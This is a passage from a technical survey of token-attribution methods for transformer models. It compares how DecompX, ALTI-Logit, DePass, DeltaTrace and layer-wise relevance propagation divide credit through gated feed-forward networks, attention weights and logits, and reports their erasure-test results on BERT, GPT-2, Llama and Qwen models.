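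Kobayashi and colleagues then left out the 1 percent of entries with the smallest scales, about eight of the 768 entries in these models. Without those entries, the average change due to the feed-forward network was only 0.09 in BERT, down from 0.21, and 0.02 in GPT-2, down from 0.15. They suspect that the large entries flag possible changes in the mix, which the normalization then mostly removes.

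The scoring rule is another possible explanation, because a few very large entries can dominate a Euclidean norm even if later layers make little use of them. Kobayashi and colleagues did not repeat the measurement with L1 distances, which would have reduced this effect. The 0.21 figure is therefore better read as the change in a norm-based score than as the change in what the rest of the model uses.

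Even so, the networks matter for explaining predictions. Leaving them out of DecompX lowered its AOPC on SST-2 from 0.627 to 0.494.

### Gated networks in current language models

Most current language models use a gated feed-forward network, which multiplies two sums together:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \big(g(xW_{\text{gate}}) \odot xW_{\text{up}}\big)\,W_{\text{down}}$$

The first sum passes through an activation function and acts as a gate that controls how much of the second sum gets through. The design is called SwiGLU when the activation function is SiLU and GeGLU when it is GELU. Llama and OLMo use SwiGLU and Gemma uses GeGLU, according to *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025).

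A token can now contribute to either factor or both. The slope rule still divides the gate's activation among the tokens, but it does not determine how to split credit between the gate and the value it multiplies.

Suppose token A supplies 2 to a neuron's gate and nothing to its other input, while token B supplies 3 to the other input and nothing to the gate. The SiLU of 2 is 1.76, so the neuron's output is 1.76 × 3 = 5.28. Without either token it would be zero. Three rules divide it as follows:

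| Rule | Token A (gate) | Token B (value) |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the whole gate as a constant | 0 | 5.28 |
| Split the product equally | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 2.94 | 2.34 |

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) uses the first rule and also holds attention weights and normalization factors constant, which turns the whole model into a linear map for one particular input. For Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models, the input tokens' parts add up to the model's final vector with a relative error of about one in a million. Yet this method would give token A in the example no credit for opening the gate. Golden's aim was to study the linear map, not to rank tokens, but the result shows that a nearly perfect sum does not determine how to divide the credit.

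The equal split is the most common choice in recent work. Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, combine it with the slope rule and pass relevance backwards from the output, as in layer-wise relevance propagation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use the same rules on Llama 3.1 8B and prove why some correction is necessary. If a neuron's gate input is $a$, its other input is $u$ and the sigmoid $\sigma$ is held constant, its output is $\sigma a u$. Multiplying each input by its gradient and adding the results gives

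$$a \cdot \sigma u + u \cdot \sigma a = 2\,\sigma a u$$

This is twice the true output, because each factor gets full credit for the product. Every gated network on a path would double the path's score, so a path through three of them would count eight times. Halving the gradient at each product prevents this. Any other pair of weights on the two factors would also work if they add up to 1, so the proof does not establish that the split must be equal. An equal split does match the Shapley values of the two factors, which are equal because the output is zero unless both are present.

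Integrated gradients give a third answer. Kobayashi and colleagues list SwiGLU among the functions that their method covers, but their formula applies to a function of one sum, and SwiGLU takes two. If token $k$ supplies $a_k$ to the gate and $u_k$ to the other input, integrating over both gives it

$$a_k\,u\int_0^1 t\,g'(ta)\,dt \;+\; u_k\int_0^1 g(ta)\,dt$$

For SiLU, the gate's share of the credit now depends on $a$. It is 56 percent in the example, where $a$ is 2, but 37 percent when $a$ is −1. The equivalence between integrated gradients and the slope rule therefore does not extend to gated networks with an equal split.

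Tests mostly evaluate these rules together. Jafari and colleagues compared RelP's scores with activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with the one from a different input and measures the effect. They used sentences in which the model has to work out who received an object. For feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for ordinary gradients. GPT-2 has no gates, so this result is evidence for the slope rule and the accompanying rules for attention and normalization, but not for the equal split. RelP also did better than gradients in Qwen2 and Gemma 2, which have gates.

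Arora and colleagues used RelP to find the neurons responsible for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's behavior almost completely, and RelP did better than integrated gradients in almost all settings. But this comparison, too, changed several rules at once.

In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) give the gate and the other input adjustable weights that add up to 1, and do the same for the attention weights and value vectors. On factual prompts, they ranked input tokens best when they put 50 to 70 percent of the weight on the values and the rest on the gates and attention weights. They ranked heads and neurons best with about 20 percent on the values. They chose an equal split as a compromise. They changed the weights for attention and feed-forward networks together in this test, so the percentages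 do not describe the gates alone.

*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) applies the slope rule and the equal split to newer models, including Gemma 4, which has additional gates in every layer. It adds a tiny number to the denominator of the slope to avoid dividing by zero.

For some models, the division must also account for steps outside the feed-forward network. Gemma 2, for example, normalizes the network's output again before adding it to the residual stream. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports that the sum of the parts had a median relative error of 0.94 when this step was overlooked, and less than one in ten million when it was included.

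## Carrying the decomposition through a whole classifier with DecompX

GlobEnc and ALTI score tokens one layer at a time and then combine the layers with rollout. DecompX drops rollout and keeps each token's contribution as a vector from the embeddings to the classifier. The contributions add up to the logit of each class, so a token can count for one class and against another. In erasure tests on BERT, DecompX did much better than the earlier methods. But it holds the attention weights fixed, so it doesn't count a token's effect on those weights.

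### What rollout loses

Rollout multiplies matrices of numbers, so it has to reduce each contribution vector to a single number before moving to the next layer. These numbers, whether norms or ALTI shares, are never negative, so they can't be used to determine whether two contributions would have reinforced each other or canceled.

Suppose the first layer adds contributions from tokens A and B to the vectors at two positions, and the second layer sets the [CLS] vector to the average of those two vectors. Different heads can give the same token's contribution opposite signs, so A might add (1, 0) at one position and (−1, 0) at the other, while B adds (0, 2) at both.

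| | A's vector | B's vector | A's share by rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| First position | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | 33% |
| Second position | (−1, 0) | (0, 2) | 33% |
| [CLS] | (0, 0) | (0, 2) | 33% |

A's two vectors cancel in [CLS], and the whole result comes from B. Rollout still gives A a third of the credit (0.5 × 0.33 + 0.5 × 0.33), whether the layer scores are norms or ALTI's distances. Rollout can also give a token too little credit. If A added (1, 0) to both positions and B added (0, 2) and (0, −2), only A would remain in [CLS], but norm-based rollout would give it just a third.

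### From the embeddings to the last layer

Modarressi and colleagues avoid this by storing a vector $x_{i\leftarrow k}$ for every position $i$ and input token $k$. A text of 20 tokens needs 400 such vectors per layer. At the start, each position holds only its own token, so $x_{i\leftarrow i}$ is the embedding and all the other vectors are zero. Each layer of BERT then updates them in four steps:

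1. Pass the vectors through the attention block, using the attention weights from the model's ordinary run, and add the residual connection:

$$u_{i\leftarrow k} = x_{i\leftarrow k} + \sum_h\sum_j \alpha^h_{i,j}\; x_{j\leftarrow k}\, W^{V,h}\, W^{O,h}$$

2. Split the layer normalization by dividing every part by the standard deviation of the complete vector.
3. Apply the feed-forward network's linear maps to each part, and multiply by the slope of the activation function in between.
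4. Add the second residual connection and split the second normalization.

Rollout lacks the vector sum over $j$ in the first step. Material from token $k$ can reach position $i$ through any position that already holds some of it, and DecompX adds the resulting vectors before measuring their length. In the example, A's part of [CLS] is therefore zero.

Each layer also adds several bias vectors. To make the parts sum to the model's real output, DecompX divides every bias $b$ among the tokens in proportion to the absolute dot product of $b$ with each token's part, as it does inside the feed-forward network. Suppose $b$ is (1, 0) and three tokens have the parts (2, 5), (−2, 0) and (0, 4). The dot products are 2, −2 and 0, so the first two tokens each get half of the bias and the third gets none. Without the absolute values, the dot products would sum to zero and the shares would be undefined.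 The rule is a convention, because the bias is the same for every input.

### A signed score for each class

BERT's classification head takes the last [CLS] vector, applies a linear map and the tanh function, and uses a second linear map to produce one logit per class. DecompX treats tanh like the other activation functions, with a slope. For each class $c$, this gives

$$\text{logit}_c = \sum_k y_{c\leftarrow k}$$

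Each $y_{c\leftarrow k}$ is already a single number, so no norm or distance is necessary. One pass gives the scores for every class.

For example, the words of a film review might add +4 ("superb"), +1 ("film") and −2.5 ("slow") to the logit for "positive", for a total of 2.5. DecompX ranks "slow" last because it lowers the logit, whereas a norm-based score would rank it second.

A token can have a large score without affecting the decision. Class probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so a token that adds 3 to every logit leaves them unchanged. Subtracting the token's score for another class removes this shared amount. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) makes a similar correction for language models by subtracting the average over the vocabulary.

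### Erasure tests and ablations

Modarressi and colleagues tested DecompX on SST-2, MNLI, HateXplain and QNLI, a task in which the model decides whether a passage answers a question. DecompX did better than the gradient-based and vector-based methods on these datasets. The table gives AOPC on SST-2 when the highest-ranked tokens are masked. It includes two versions of DecompX with a component left out. The version of GlobEnc shown also accounts for the feed-forward network.

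| Method | AOPC |
|---|---|
| DecompX | 0.627 |
| DecompX without the feed-forward networks | 0.494 |
| ALTI | 0.416 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 |
| GlobEnc with the feed-forward networks | 0.326 |
| DecompX without the classification head | 0.288 |

In another test on SST-2, masking all but the 10 percent of tokens that DecompX ranked highest lowered accuracy by only 2.64 points.

The classification head matters most. Leaving it out worsens the result by 0.339, compared with 0.133 for the feed-forward networks. Without the head, DecompX has to score each token by the length of its part of [CLS], and a length has no sign and is not specific to any class. On SST-2, this version does worse than GlobEnc, which uses rollout, but it does better on the other three datasets. Propagating vectors therefore helps on those three, but propagation alone cannot explain the full method's lead on SST-2.

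Signed scores have an advantage in this test. In the film review, masking "superb" and then "slow" would leave a logit of 1 if the parts were independent, while masking "superb" and then "film" would leave −2.5. The comparison with gradients is therefore not quite fair, because Modarressi and colleagues reduced the gradient scores to Euclidean norms, even though both gradient methods can produce signed scores. Some of the gap between 0.627 and 0.340 may come from the sign rather than the decomposition.

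Distributing the biases among the tokens seems to matter more for making the parts add up to the class score than for ranking the tokens. Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, ran DecompX without biases on seven vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens. The parts no longer added up, with an average error of 11.3 on ViT-L and far larger errors on some other models. But dropping the biases from their own gradient method on EVA2-S lowered the method's AOPC only from 50.5 to 50.3 on a scale of 0 to 100.

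### Memory, time and a cheaper route

According to Mehri and colleagues, DecompX needs more time and memory than one ordinary run of the model, by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of tokens. For BERT's maximum input of 512 tokens, the vectors between two layers take up about 0.8 gigabytes at 32-bit precision, compared with 1.6 megabytes in the ordinary run. For 8,192 tokens in a model with vectors of 4,096 entries, they would take up about 550 gigabytes even at 16 bits. Modarressi and colleagues did not test GPT-2 or the encoder-decoder model T5 because they lacked the computing resources.

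The amount of computation DecompX needs also limits what researchers can do with its scores. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, trained sentiment classifiers to rely on the words that people had marked as evidence. DecompX took too much computation to use in the training itself, so they trained on scores that were faster to compute, such as top-layer attention, and used DecompX to check the result. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the marked words, top-layer attention rose from 35.6 to 78.6, while DecompX barely changed, from 58.5 to 58.4. The training made the attention weights look more sensible, but there was little evidence that the model relied on different words.

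There is a cheaper way to get nearly the same scores for one class. With the attention weights, standard deviations and slopes held fixed, and the biases left out, every step in DecompX is linear. A token's score is then its embedding multiplied by a gradient:

$$y_{c\leftarrow k} = x_k \cdot \frac{\partial\, \text{logit}_c}{\partial x_k}\bigg|_{\text{fixed}}$$

A single backward pass computes this for all tokens, but it has to be repeated for each class and does not give the contribution vectors inside the model. Mehri and colleagues tested such a gradient method alongside DecompX, and their results fit the algebra. In a deletion test, the two methods scored within two points of each other (out of 100) on six of the seven vision models. The exception was EVA2-S, where DecompX scored 46.8 and the gradient method 64.1. EVA2-S has gated feed-forward networks, for which DecompX has no rule.

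### Tokens that steer attention

The main objection to DecompX is that its first step treats attention weights as fixed and follows only the value vectors. These weights depend on the text, because the model computes them from queries and keys. A token can therefore determine which words the model attends to without DecompX counting that effect as part of the token's contribution.

Suppose a model judges the text "The food was good but the service was bad. Rate the food." At the last position, one head gives a weight of 0.9 to "good" and 0.1 to "bad". At full weight, "good" would add 4 to the positive logit and "bad" would subtract 4, so the head adds 3.6 − 0.4 = 3.2. A decomposition that holds these weights fixed assigns 3.6 to "good", −0.4 to "bad" and 0 to the final "food". But masking only the final "food" would make the head weight "good" and "bad" equally, which would remove the entire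 3.2.

The scores still sum exactly to 3.2. As with Golden's linear map, this follows from holding the weights fixed and does not guarantee that the split is correct.

In some cases, no set of scores can both match the effect of removing each feature alone and sum to the model's output. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that outputs 1 if either of two features is present, much like the review with both "superb" and "wonderful". When both features are present, removing either one leaves the output at 1, so scores that match the individual removals must both be zero and cannot sum to 1. They rate DecompX the best of the eight methods they tested.

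Steering also occurs in real models. GPT-2 small can complete "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to" with "Alice". Earlier work found that certain heads detect the repeated name and write this information to the last position. There it enters the queries of later heads, which copy "Alice" instead of "Bob". In 100 such sentences, Chen and colleagues traced credit through queries and keys as well as values. In every trace through the copying heads' queries, the heads that suppress the repeated name appeared among the sources, with a median rank of 1. DecompX would miss this influence of the second "Bob".

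They also compared two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation on GPT-2 small. AttnLRP passes relevance through the softmax, while CP-LRP holds the attention weights fixed. Each method assigns credit to a name for predicting its own repetition, and the suppressing heads should reduce that credit. The reduction was 89 percent with AttnLRP and 67 percent with CP-LRP, measured against the credit an unrelated name would get. Chen and colleagues point out that no ground truth exists for this comparison.

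An erasure test on 300 ordinary sentences gave a similar order. The score is the gap between two curves of the target word's probability, one from erasing the least relevant tokens first and the other from erasing the most relevant first. AttnLRP scored 0.066, CP-LRP 0.049 and Chen and colleagues' method 0.085. But Information Flow Routes, which also follows no credit through queries or keys, scored 0.084, so fixed attention weights do not by themselves prevent a good ranking.

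### Why hold the attention weights fixed?

Defenders of DecompX can reply that it measures only what each token supplied, given where the model attended. Hong and colleagues also fix the attention weights in DePass, arguing that this removes second-order effects, in which a change to one component alters how the model processes another. DePass also outperformed gradient and attention baselines in tests that masked the top-ranked tokens in Llama-2 13B, including on sentences like the one about Alice and Bob.

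Hong and colleagues also used DePass to reduce the effect of false statements in prompts. Adding such statements to factual prompts lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1 8B from 60.6 to 3.3 percent. They used DePass to find the tokens that contributed most to a direction in the model's vectors associated with untruthfulness. Masking those tokens raised accuracy to 59.2 percent, compared with 16.0 percent for an earlier masking method. With two Qwen2 models, however, the earlier method did better on multiple-choice questions.

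A second reply is that the obvious remedy can make the scores worse. Ordinary gradients do pass through the softmax. When Mehri and colleagues restored this path in their method on EVA2-S, AOPC fell from 50.5 to 45.5. The derivative suggests a reason. Let $s_{i,j}$ be the score before the softmax and $g_j$ the effect that token $j$'s value vector would have at full weight. Jantsch and colleagues derive a formula equivalent to

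$$\frac{\partial}{\partial s_{i,j}} \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\, g_k = \alpha_{i,j}\Big(g_j - \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\, g_k\Big)$$

For "good" in the restaurant review, this is 0.9 × (4 − 3.2) = 0.72. If the final "food" raised the weight on "good" to 0.99, the derivative would drop to about 0.08. The gradient shrinks as the weight approaches 1 because a small change to the scores then barely changes the output. Even so, Jantsch and colleagues got their best token rankings when they gave part of the credit to gates and attention weights, so following values alone may not be ideal either.

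Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, avoid the problem with small changes by comparing two complete runs, one with the original text and one in which an end-of-sequence token replaces each token under study. If $P$ holds the attention weights and $V$ the value vectors, the change in a head's output is exactly

$$\Delta(PV) = \bar{P}\,\Delta V + \Delta P\,\bar{V}$$

where the bars mark averages over the two runs. The first term gives credit to the values, and the second gives credit to whatever changed the weights. Suppose that masking "good", "bad" and the final "food" makes the weights equal and the value vectors zero, and that the change in weights comes entirely from "food". The two rules then divide the head's output as follows:

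| Rule | "good" | "bad" | Final "food" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights fixed | 3.6 | −0.4 | 0 | 3.2 |
| DeltaTrace | 2.8 | −1.2 | 1.6 | 3.2 |

Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace on Qwen3-8B with 13 sets of retrieval and reasoning problems. In one deletion test, it had the best average score of seven methods on ten of the 13 sets. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, it scored 0.232, against 0.349 for the next best method (lower is better). Its extra memory grows only linearly with the length of the text because it passes slopes backwards instead of storing a vector for every pair of tokens.

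DeltaTrace differs from the other methods in how it treats every component, not only attention weights, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of giving credit for attention weights. Its scores also depend on the replacement token. Replacing "food" with a token that left the head attending to "good" would give "food" little or no credit for steering, even if it had the same role in the original run.

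## Token contributions to next-word predictions in language models

A fine-tuned classifier chooses between a few labels, but a language model chooses its next token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. The tokens that explain its choice depend on which alternative the choice is compared with. "Keys" may explain why a model continued "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" instead of "is", but it explains little about why the model preferred "are" to "were". Researchers therefore measure how much each token adds to the logit of one word and subtract what it adds to the logit of the other. They have done this in models with up to 3 billion parameters, and have scored tokens in other ways in models with up to 70 billion. Different methods work best in GPT-2 and Llama.

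### From the last vector to a word's logit

A decoder predicts the next token from the last-layer vector at the last position, which can depend on every earlier token. Each generated token is a new prediction, so a 200-token answer can require 200 sets of contribution scores.

Most current decoders are pre-LN, so each block adds its output to the residual stream without renormalizing the sum. If $x_T^0$ is the embedding at the last position $T$, and $a_T^\ell$ and $m_T^\ell$ are the outputs of the attention block and the feed-forward network in layer $\ell$, the final vector is

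$$x_T^L = x_T^0 + \sum_\ell a_T^\ell + \sum_\ell m_T^\ell$$

The model has a learned output vector $u_w$ for every word $w$ in its vocabulary. The logit of $w$ is the dot product of $u_w$ with the final vector. If that vector is a sum of contribution vectors $c_k$, the logit is a sum too:

$$\text{logit}_w = \sum_k c_k \cdot u_w$$

Each term is a signed share of a word's logit. Most models normalize the final vector again before computing the logits. If the divisor is held fixed, this normalization applies the same linear operation to every part of the vector, so the terms still add up to the logit. Contribution weights project each token's part onto the attention output, whereas these terms project it onto a word's vector, so the same token can have a different score for each word.

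To explain why the model preferred $w$ to another word $f$, called the foil, subtract the two shares:

$$c_k \cdot u_w - c_k \cdot u_f = c_k \cdot (u_w - u_f)$$

Suppose the output vector is (2, 1) for "are" and (2, −1) for "is", and the tokens of "The keys to the cabinet" make these contributions:

| Tokens | Contribution vector | Adds to "are" | Adds to "is" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
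| keys | (1, 2) | 4 | 0 | +4 |
| cabinet | (2, −1) | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| The, to, the | (0.5, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | (3.5, 1) | 8 | 6 | +2 |

The vectors for "keys" and "cabinet" have the same length, so their norms do not distinguish them. Their contributions to the logit for "are" differ only slightly, with 4 from "keys" and 3 from "cabinet". "Cabinet" adds even more to the logit for "is", so it only appears to support the plural verb when the logit for "are" is considered alone. Only the difference between each token's contributions to the two logits shows that "keys" favors the plural and "cabinet" the singular. The total difference of 2 makes "are" about 7.4 times as probable as "is".

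The foil, the alternative token that a prediction is compared with, has to suit the question being studied. Both "are" and "were" are plural, so comparing them would cancel most of the contribution from "keys" and leave the contribution from whatever in the context determines the tense.

### ALTI-Logit

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) combines this projection with ALTI. The method first splits each attention block's output at the last position into one part for each position it attends to, holding the attention weights and the normalization divisor fixed. The dot product of each part with $u_w$ is how much the block adds to the logit of $w$ by attending to that position.

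By the middle of the model, the vector at a position is a mixture of several tokens. ALTI-Logit therefore passes each position's logits back to the input tokens in proportion to ALTI's shares. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, the model is about to predict "time". The second position adds 10 logits and the third adds 4. The token "upon" accounts for half of the vector at the second position and a quarter of the vector at the third, so it gets 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6 logits. The token's score is the sum of these amounts over all layers. A simpler version, Logit, skips the mixing step and assigns all of the second position's logits to the second token.

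ALTI-Logit uses signed vectors for the last step, from a position to the predicted word, and ALTI's non-negative shares for everything before that. If the vector at a position raises the logit, every token mixed into that vector gets positive credit, even one whose own part lowers it.

The feed-forward networks at the last position also add logits. ALTI-Logit reports these separately instead of dividing them among tokens. Ferrando and colleagues found a neuron in these networks that favors singular nouns after "this" or "that", such as "movie" over "movies", and another that favors plural nouns after "these" or "those".

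The method was tested on GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Most of the data came from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which changing one word makes a grammatical sentence ungrammatical, such as "Karla could listen to herself" and "Karla could listen to himself". Linguistic rules identify the earlier word that determines which version is correct, here "Karla". The rest of the data consisted of longer sentences that test subject–verb agreement and sentences like the one about Alice and Bob.

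The measure was the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1 divided by the rank of the deciding word. A method that always ranks this word first scores 1, and one that always ranks it second scores 0.5. Logit and ALTI-Logit both scored higher than gradients and than erasing one token at a time. ALTI-Logit's advantage over Logit was clearest in the agreement sentences, where the subject can be far from the verb and the subject's information has more chance to spread to other positions.

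When GPT-2 XL chose the ungrammatical word, the deciding word had usually added less to the logit difference. This is some evidence that the scores reflect the model's behavior, since the linguistic rule is the same whether the model is right or wrong.

Logit projection also helps with word alignment. Ferrando and colleagues linked each English word to the German word whose encoder vector added most to the English word's logit. In the best layer, the alignment error rate was 26.0, compared with 41.4 for norms and 38.8 for distances. Norms had reached 25.0 with input-word pairing, which links the word the decoder has just received. The logit-based method instead links the word the decoder is about to predict, even if that word is not the model's first choice.

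### From logits to probabilities

A share of a logit does not show how much a token changes the probability of a word. Oh and Schuler address this in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*. Like DecompX, their method carries a vector for each input token through all the layers, but it uses the tangent rule for the feed-forward networks and collects the biases in a separate vector. At the end, each token $k$ has a share $z_k$ of the logits of the whole vocabulary. They subtract it from the full logits $z$ and apply the softmax again:

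$$\Delta\mathrm{LP}_k = \log_2 P(w) - \log_2 P_{-k}(w), \qquad P_{-k} = \mathrm{softmax}(z - z_k)$$

If "are" and "is" were the only words in the vocabulary, "are" would have a probability of 0.88 in the example. Subtracting the share of "keys" changes the logits of "are" and "is" from 8 and 6 to 4 and 6, which lowers the probability of "are" to 0.12 and gives "keys" a score of 2.9 bits. Subtracting the share of "cabinet" instead raises the probability to 0.98, for a score of −0.16 bits. On the logit scale, "cabinet" has half the effect of "keys", but removing it changes the probability only slightly because the probability is already high.

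The method erases a token arithmetically, without rerunning the model, so the attention weights and everything else that depended on the token stay the same. This lets it score every context token from a single run. Because log-probabilities add up along a sequence, it can also score a token's importance for a word split into several tokens or for a whole phrase.

Oh and Schuler applied the measure to OPT-125M, using newspaper text and a mixed corpus that includes broadcasts and telephone conversations. They examined the highest-scoring context word for each of 162,882 predicted words. The best predictor of that context word's score was how often the two words occur together, as "wedding" and "groom" do. Grammatical links between the two words were the next best predictor, and whether they referred to the same thing added little.

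Within a sentence, the highest-scoring words were grammatically linked to the predicted word 56 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for randomly chosen words. For personal pronouns, the highest-scoring context word belonged to an earlier mention of the same person or thing only 27 percent of the time, while picking the most recent pronoun worked 37 percent of the time. The highest-scoring word did so for 61 percent of singular proper nouns, largely because names tend to be repeated word for word.

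These results describe one small model. They also depend on the decomposition being right, because none of the three experiments checked the scores against the effect of deleting words from the input. The scores correlated only weakly with attention weights and gradients, so they measure something different, but they aren't necessarily more accurate.

### Information Flow Routes

*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) produces a graph showing which positions in which layers matter for the vector at a later position, instead of one score per token. The method computes how much each head contributes to the residual stream and combines the heads of each attention block, according to *The Same But Different* (2024), a study of multilingual language models that used it.

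*The Same But Different* compares Information Flow Routes with path patching, which replaces the signal along one connection with the signal from a slightly different input. Path patching needs pairs of inputs that differ only in the feature of interest, such as a singular and a plural subject. Information Flow Routes needs only the original text, so it can run on any sentence. However, it tends to find larger circuits and more generic components, which take part in many predictions. Its graph also shows contributions to vectors rather than to a particular word, so it does not by itself explain why the model gave "are" a higher probability than "is".

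### The decomposed forward pass in DePass

DePass, by Hong and colleagues, follows any set of parts through the model, whether they belong to tokens, heads, neurons or directions in the residual stream. To score tokens, it starts from the embeddings and carries the parts through attention and normalization as DecompX does. Unlike DecompX, it handles the feed-forward networks by keeping each neuron's activation from the ordinary run and dividing that neuron's output among the parts.

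After the last layer, DePass projects each part onto the predicted word's output vector. The resulting scores sum to the word's logit. Unlike ALTI-Logit, DePass also divides the feed-forward networks' output among the scores.

To divide a neuron's output, let $a_m$ be the dot product of the neuron's input weights with part $m$. That part's share of the neuron's output is a softmax:

$$\alpha_m = \frac{e^{a_m}}{\sum_{m'} e^{a_{m'}}}$$

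If two tokens supply 3 and −2 to a neuron whose activation is 1, the softmax assigns 0.993 of the output to the first and 0.007 to the second. The slope rule would give them 3 and −2. Softmax shares are never negative and always add up to 1, so they cannot split one neuron's output into two large, opposing amounts. The formulas describe an ungated network, but the Llama and Qwen2 models in the tests have gates.

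A softmax also gives a share to tokens that supply nothing, because $e^0 = 1$. If one token supplies 3 and 99 others supply 0, the first gets only 17 percent of the output, and the other 99 share the remaining 83 percent. A token's score can therefore depend on how many parts there are. This happens on a small scale in an example from Hong and colleagues, "Catalonia belongs to the continent of". The pieces "Catal" and "onia" score 6.16 and 1.27, or 7.43 together. When DePass treats "Catalonia" as one part from the start, the word scores 6.38, and the scores of most other words rise slightly. Under the slope rule, the total would not depend on the grouping.

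Hong and colleagues admit that the softmax is a heuristic and defend it with erasure tests on Llama-2 7B, using factual prompts such as "Audible.com is owned by". Masking the top 10 percent of tokens changed the probability of the right answer by an average of 81 percent when tokens were ranked by softmax shares, and 59 percent when they were ranked by a linear division. Keeping only the top half of the tokens changed the probability by 82 percent with softmax shares and 92 percent with the linear division; in this test, a smaller change is better. Even the softmax ranking lost most of the probability, perhaps because half of a short prompt is rarely enough to convey the question.

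### Token scores from DePass

The main token-level tests used the same factual prompts and sentences like the one about Alice and Bob. In Llama-2 13B, DePass outperformed three gradient and three attention baselines, including rollout, when the top-ranked tokens were masked. When only the top tokens remained, all the methods did about equally well, with the attention-based methods slightly ahead. Hong and colleagues repeated the tests on five smaller Llama and Qwen2 models. They did not compare DePass with DecompX, ALTI-Logit or layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), so the results don't show whether it outperforms other decompositions.

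They present scores for individual words without subtracting a foil, but their published numbers make the subtraction possible. For "The capital of France is", they give the token scores for two continuations, "Paris" and "known":

| Token | "Paris" | "known" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | −0.30 | 0.09 | −0.39 |
| The | 1.20 | 1.91 | −0.71 |
| capital | 8.94 | 6.00 | +2.94 |
| of | 1.02 | 1.41 | −0.39 |
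| France | 5.06 | 1.80 | +3.26 |
| is | 1.20 | 1.41 | −0.21 |
| Total | 17.12 | 12.62 | +4.50 |

"Capital" has the highest score for both "Paris" and "known", and for "Paris" it is well ahead of "France". But it adds two-thirds as much to "known" as it does to "Paris". When the scores for "known" are subtracted from those for "Paris", "France" ranks first.

The same parts can explain an activation inside the model. Hong and colleagues studied a feature related to climate change from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's vectors as combinations of more interpretable directions. In Llama-3.1 8B, this feature had an activation of 7.5 at the word "environmental". The word "climate", 21 tokens earlier, contributed 9.4, while "environmental" itself contributed −0.7. Without the decomposition, one might think the feature had responded to "environmental".

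The masking test with false statements, in which DePass restored most of Llama-3.1 8B's accuracy, also covered Llama-3.1 70B. The false statements cut the larger model's accuracy on factual prompts from 72.2 to 9.5 percent. Masking the tokens that DePass identified as responsible raised it to 55.6 percent, while the earlier masking method raised it to 33.3 percent. On multiple-choice questions the two methods were much closer, with 76.9 percent for DePass and 74.5 percent for the earlier method.

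### Heads, neurons and directions

To score heads, DePass assigns one part to each head in a layer and one to the residual stream, then carries these parts to the output. It scores neurons the same way. Hong and colleagues disabled the components with the highest or lowest scores and measured accuracy on the name sentences and on factual questions. In Llama-2 7B, disabling the top components by DePass score reduced accuracy faster than disabling the top components by norm or by activation times gradient, and disabling the bottom ones reduced it less. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that the norm of a head's output was a poor guide to how much the model depended on that head.

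DePass is also faster than disabling neurons one at a time. It scored the 11,008 neurons in a middle layer of Llama-2 7B in 7 seconds instead of 321, and the speedups for two Llama-3.2 models were 60-fold and 81-fold. But the activation-times-gradient baseline needs only one backward pass to score all neurons, so only better accuracy would justify using DePass instead.

A third use is to split a vector by direction. Hong and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize a prompt's language from the vectors in Llama-3.1 8B. They split the vectors at layer 15 into the directions the classifier used and the remainder, and followed both parts to the output. Their prompts, in English, French and German, asked for the native language of the mathematician Thomas Joannes Stieltjes. The remainder produced words such as "Dutch" and "Holland" each time, whereas the language part produced common words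 in the prompt's language, such as "nicht" and "keine" for German. The evidence is a few prompts and a plot of clusters, which illustrate the technique but provide little test of it.

### Finding the subject of a verb

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compared methods that earlier papers had tested only separately. It used them to explain the difference between the logits of the singular and plural verb forms on about 29,000 natural sentences. A good method should rank the verb's subject highest. The comparison included ALTI-Logit, AttnLRP, and a version of LRP that holds attention weights fixed. The table shows the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) on sentences where the model chose the right verb form.

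| Method | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| LRP, attention fixed | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| AttnLRP | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Gradient | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Gradient × input | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Random scores | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

In GPT-2, both methods that treat the attention weights as fixed outperform AttnLRP, which also traces credit through those weights. In Llama, AttnLRP outperforms both. Arras and colleagues could not explain the reversal, since the two models have mostly similar components. It weakens any general claim about whether to trace credit through the attention weights, including claims based on GPT-2 alone.

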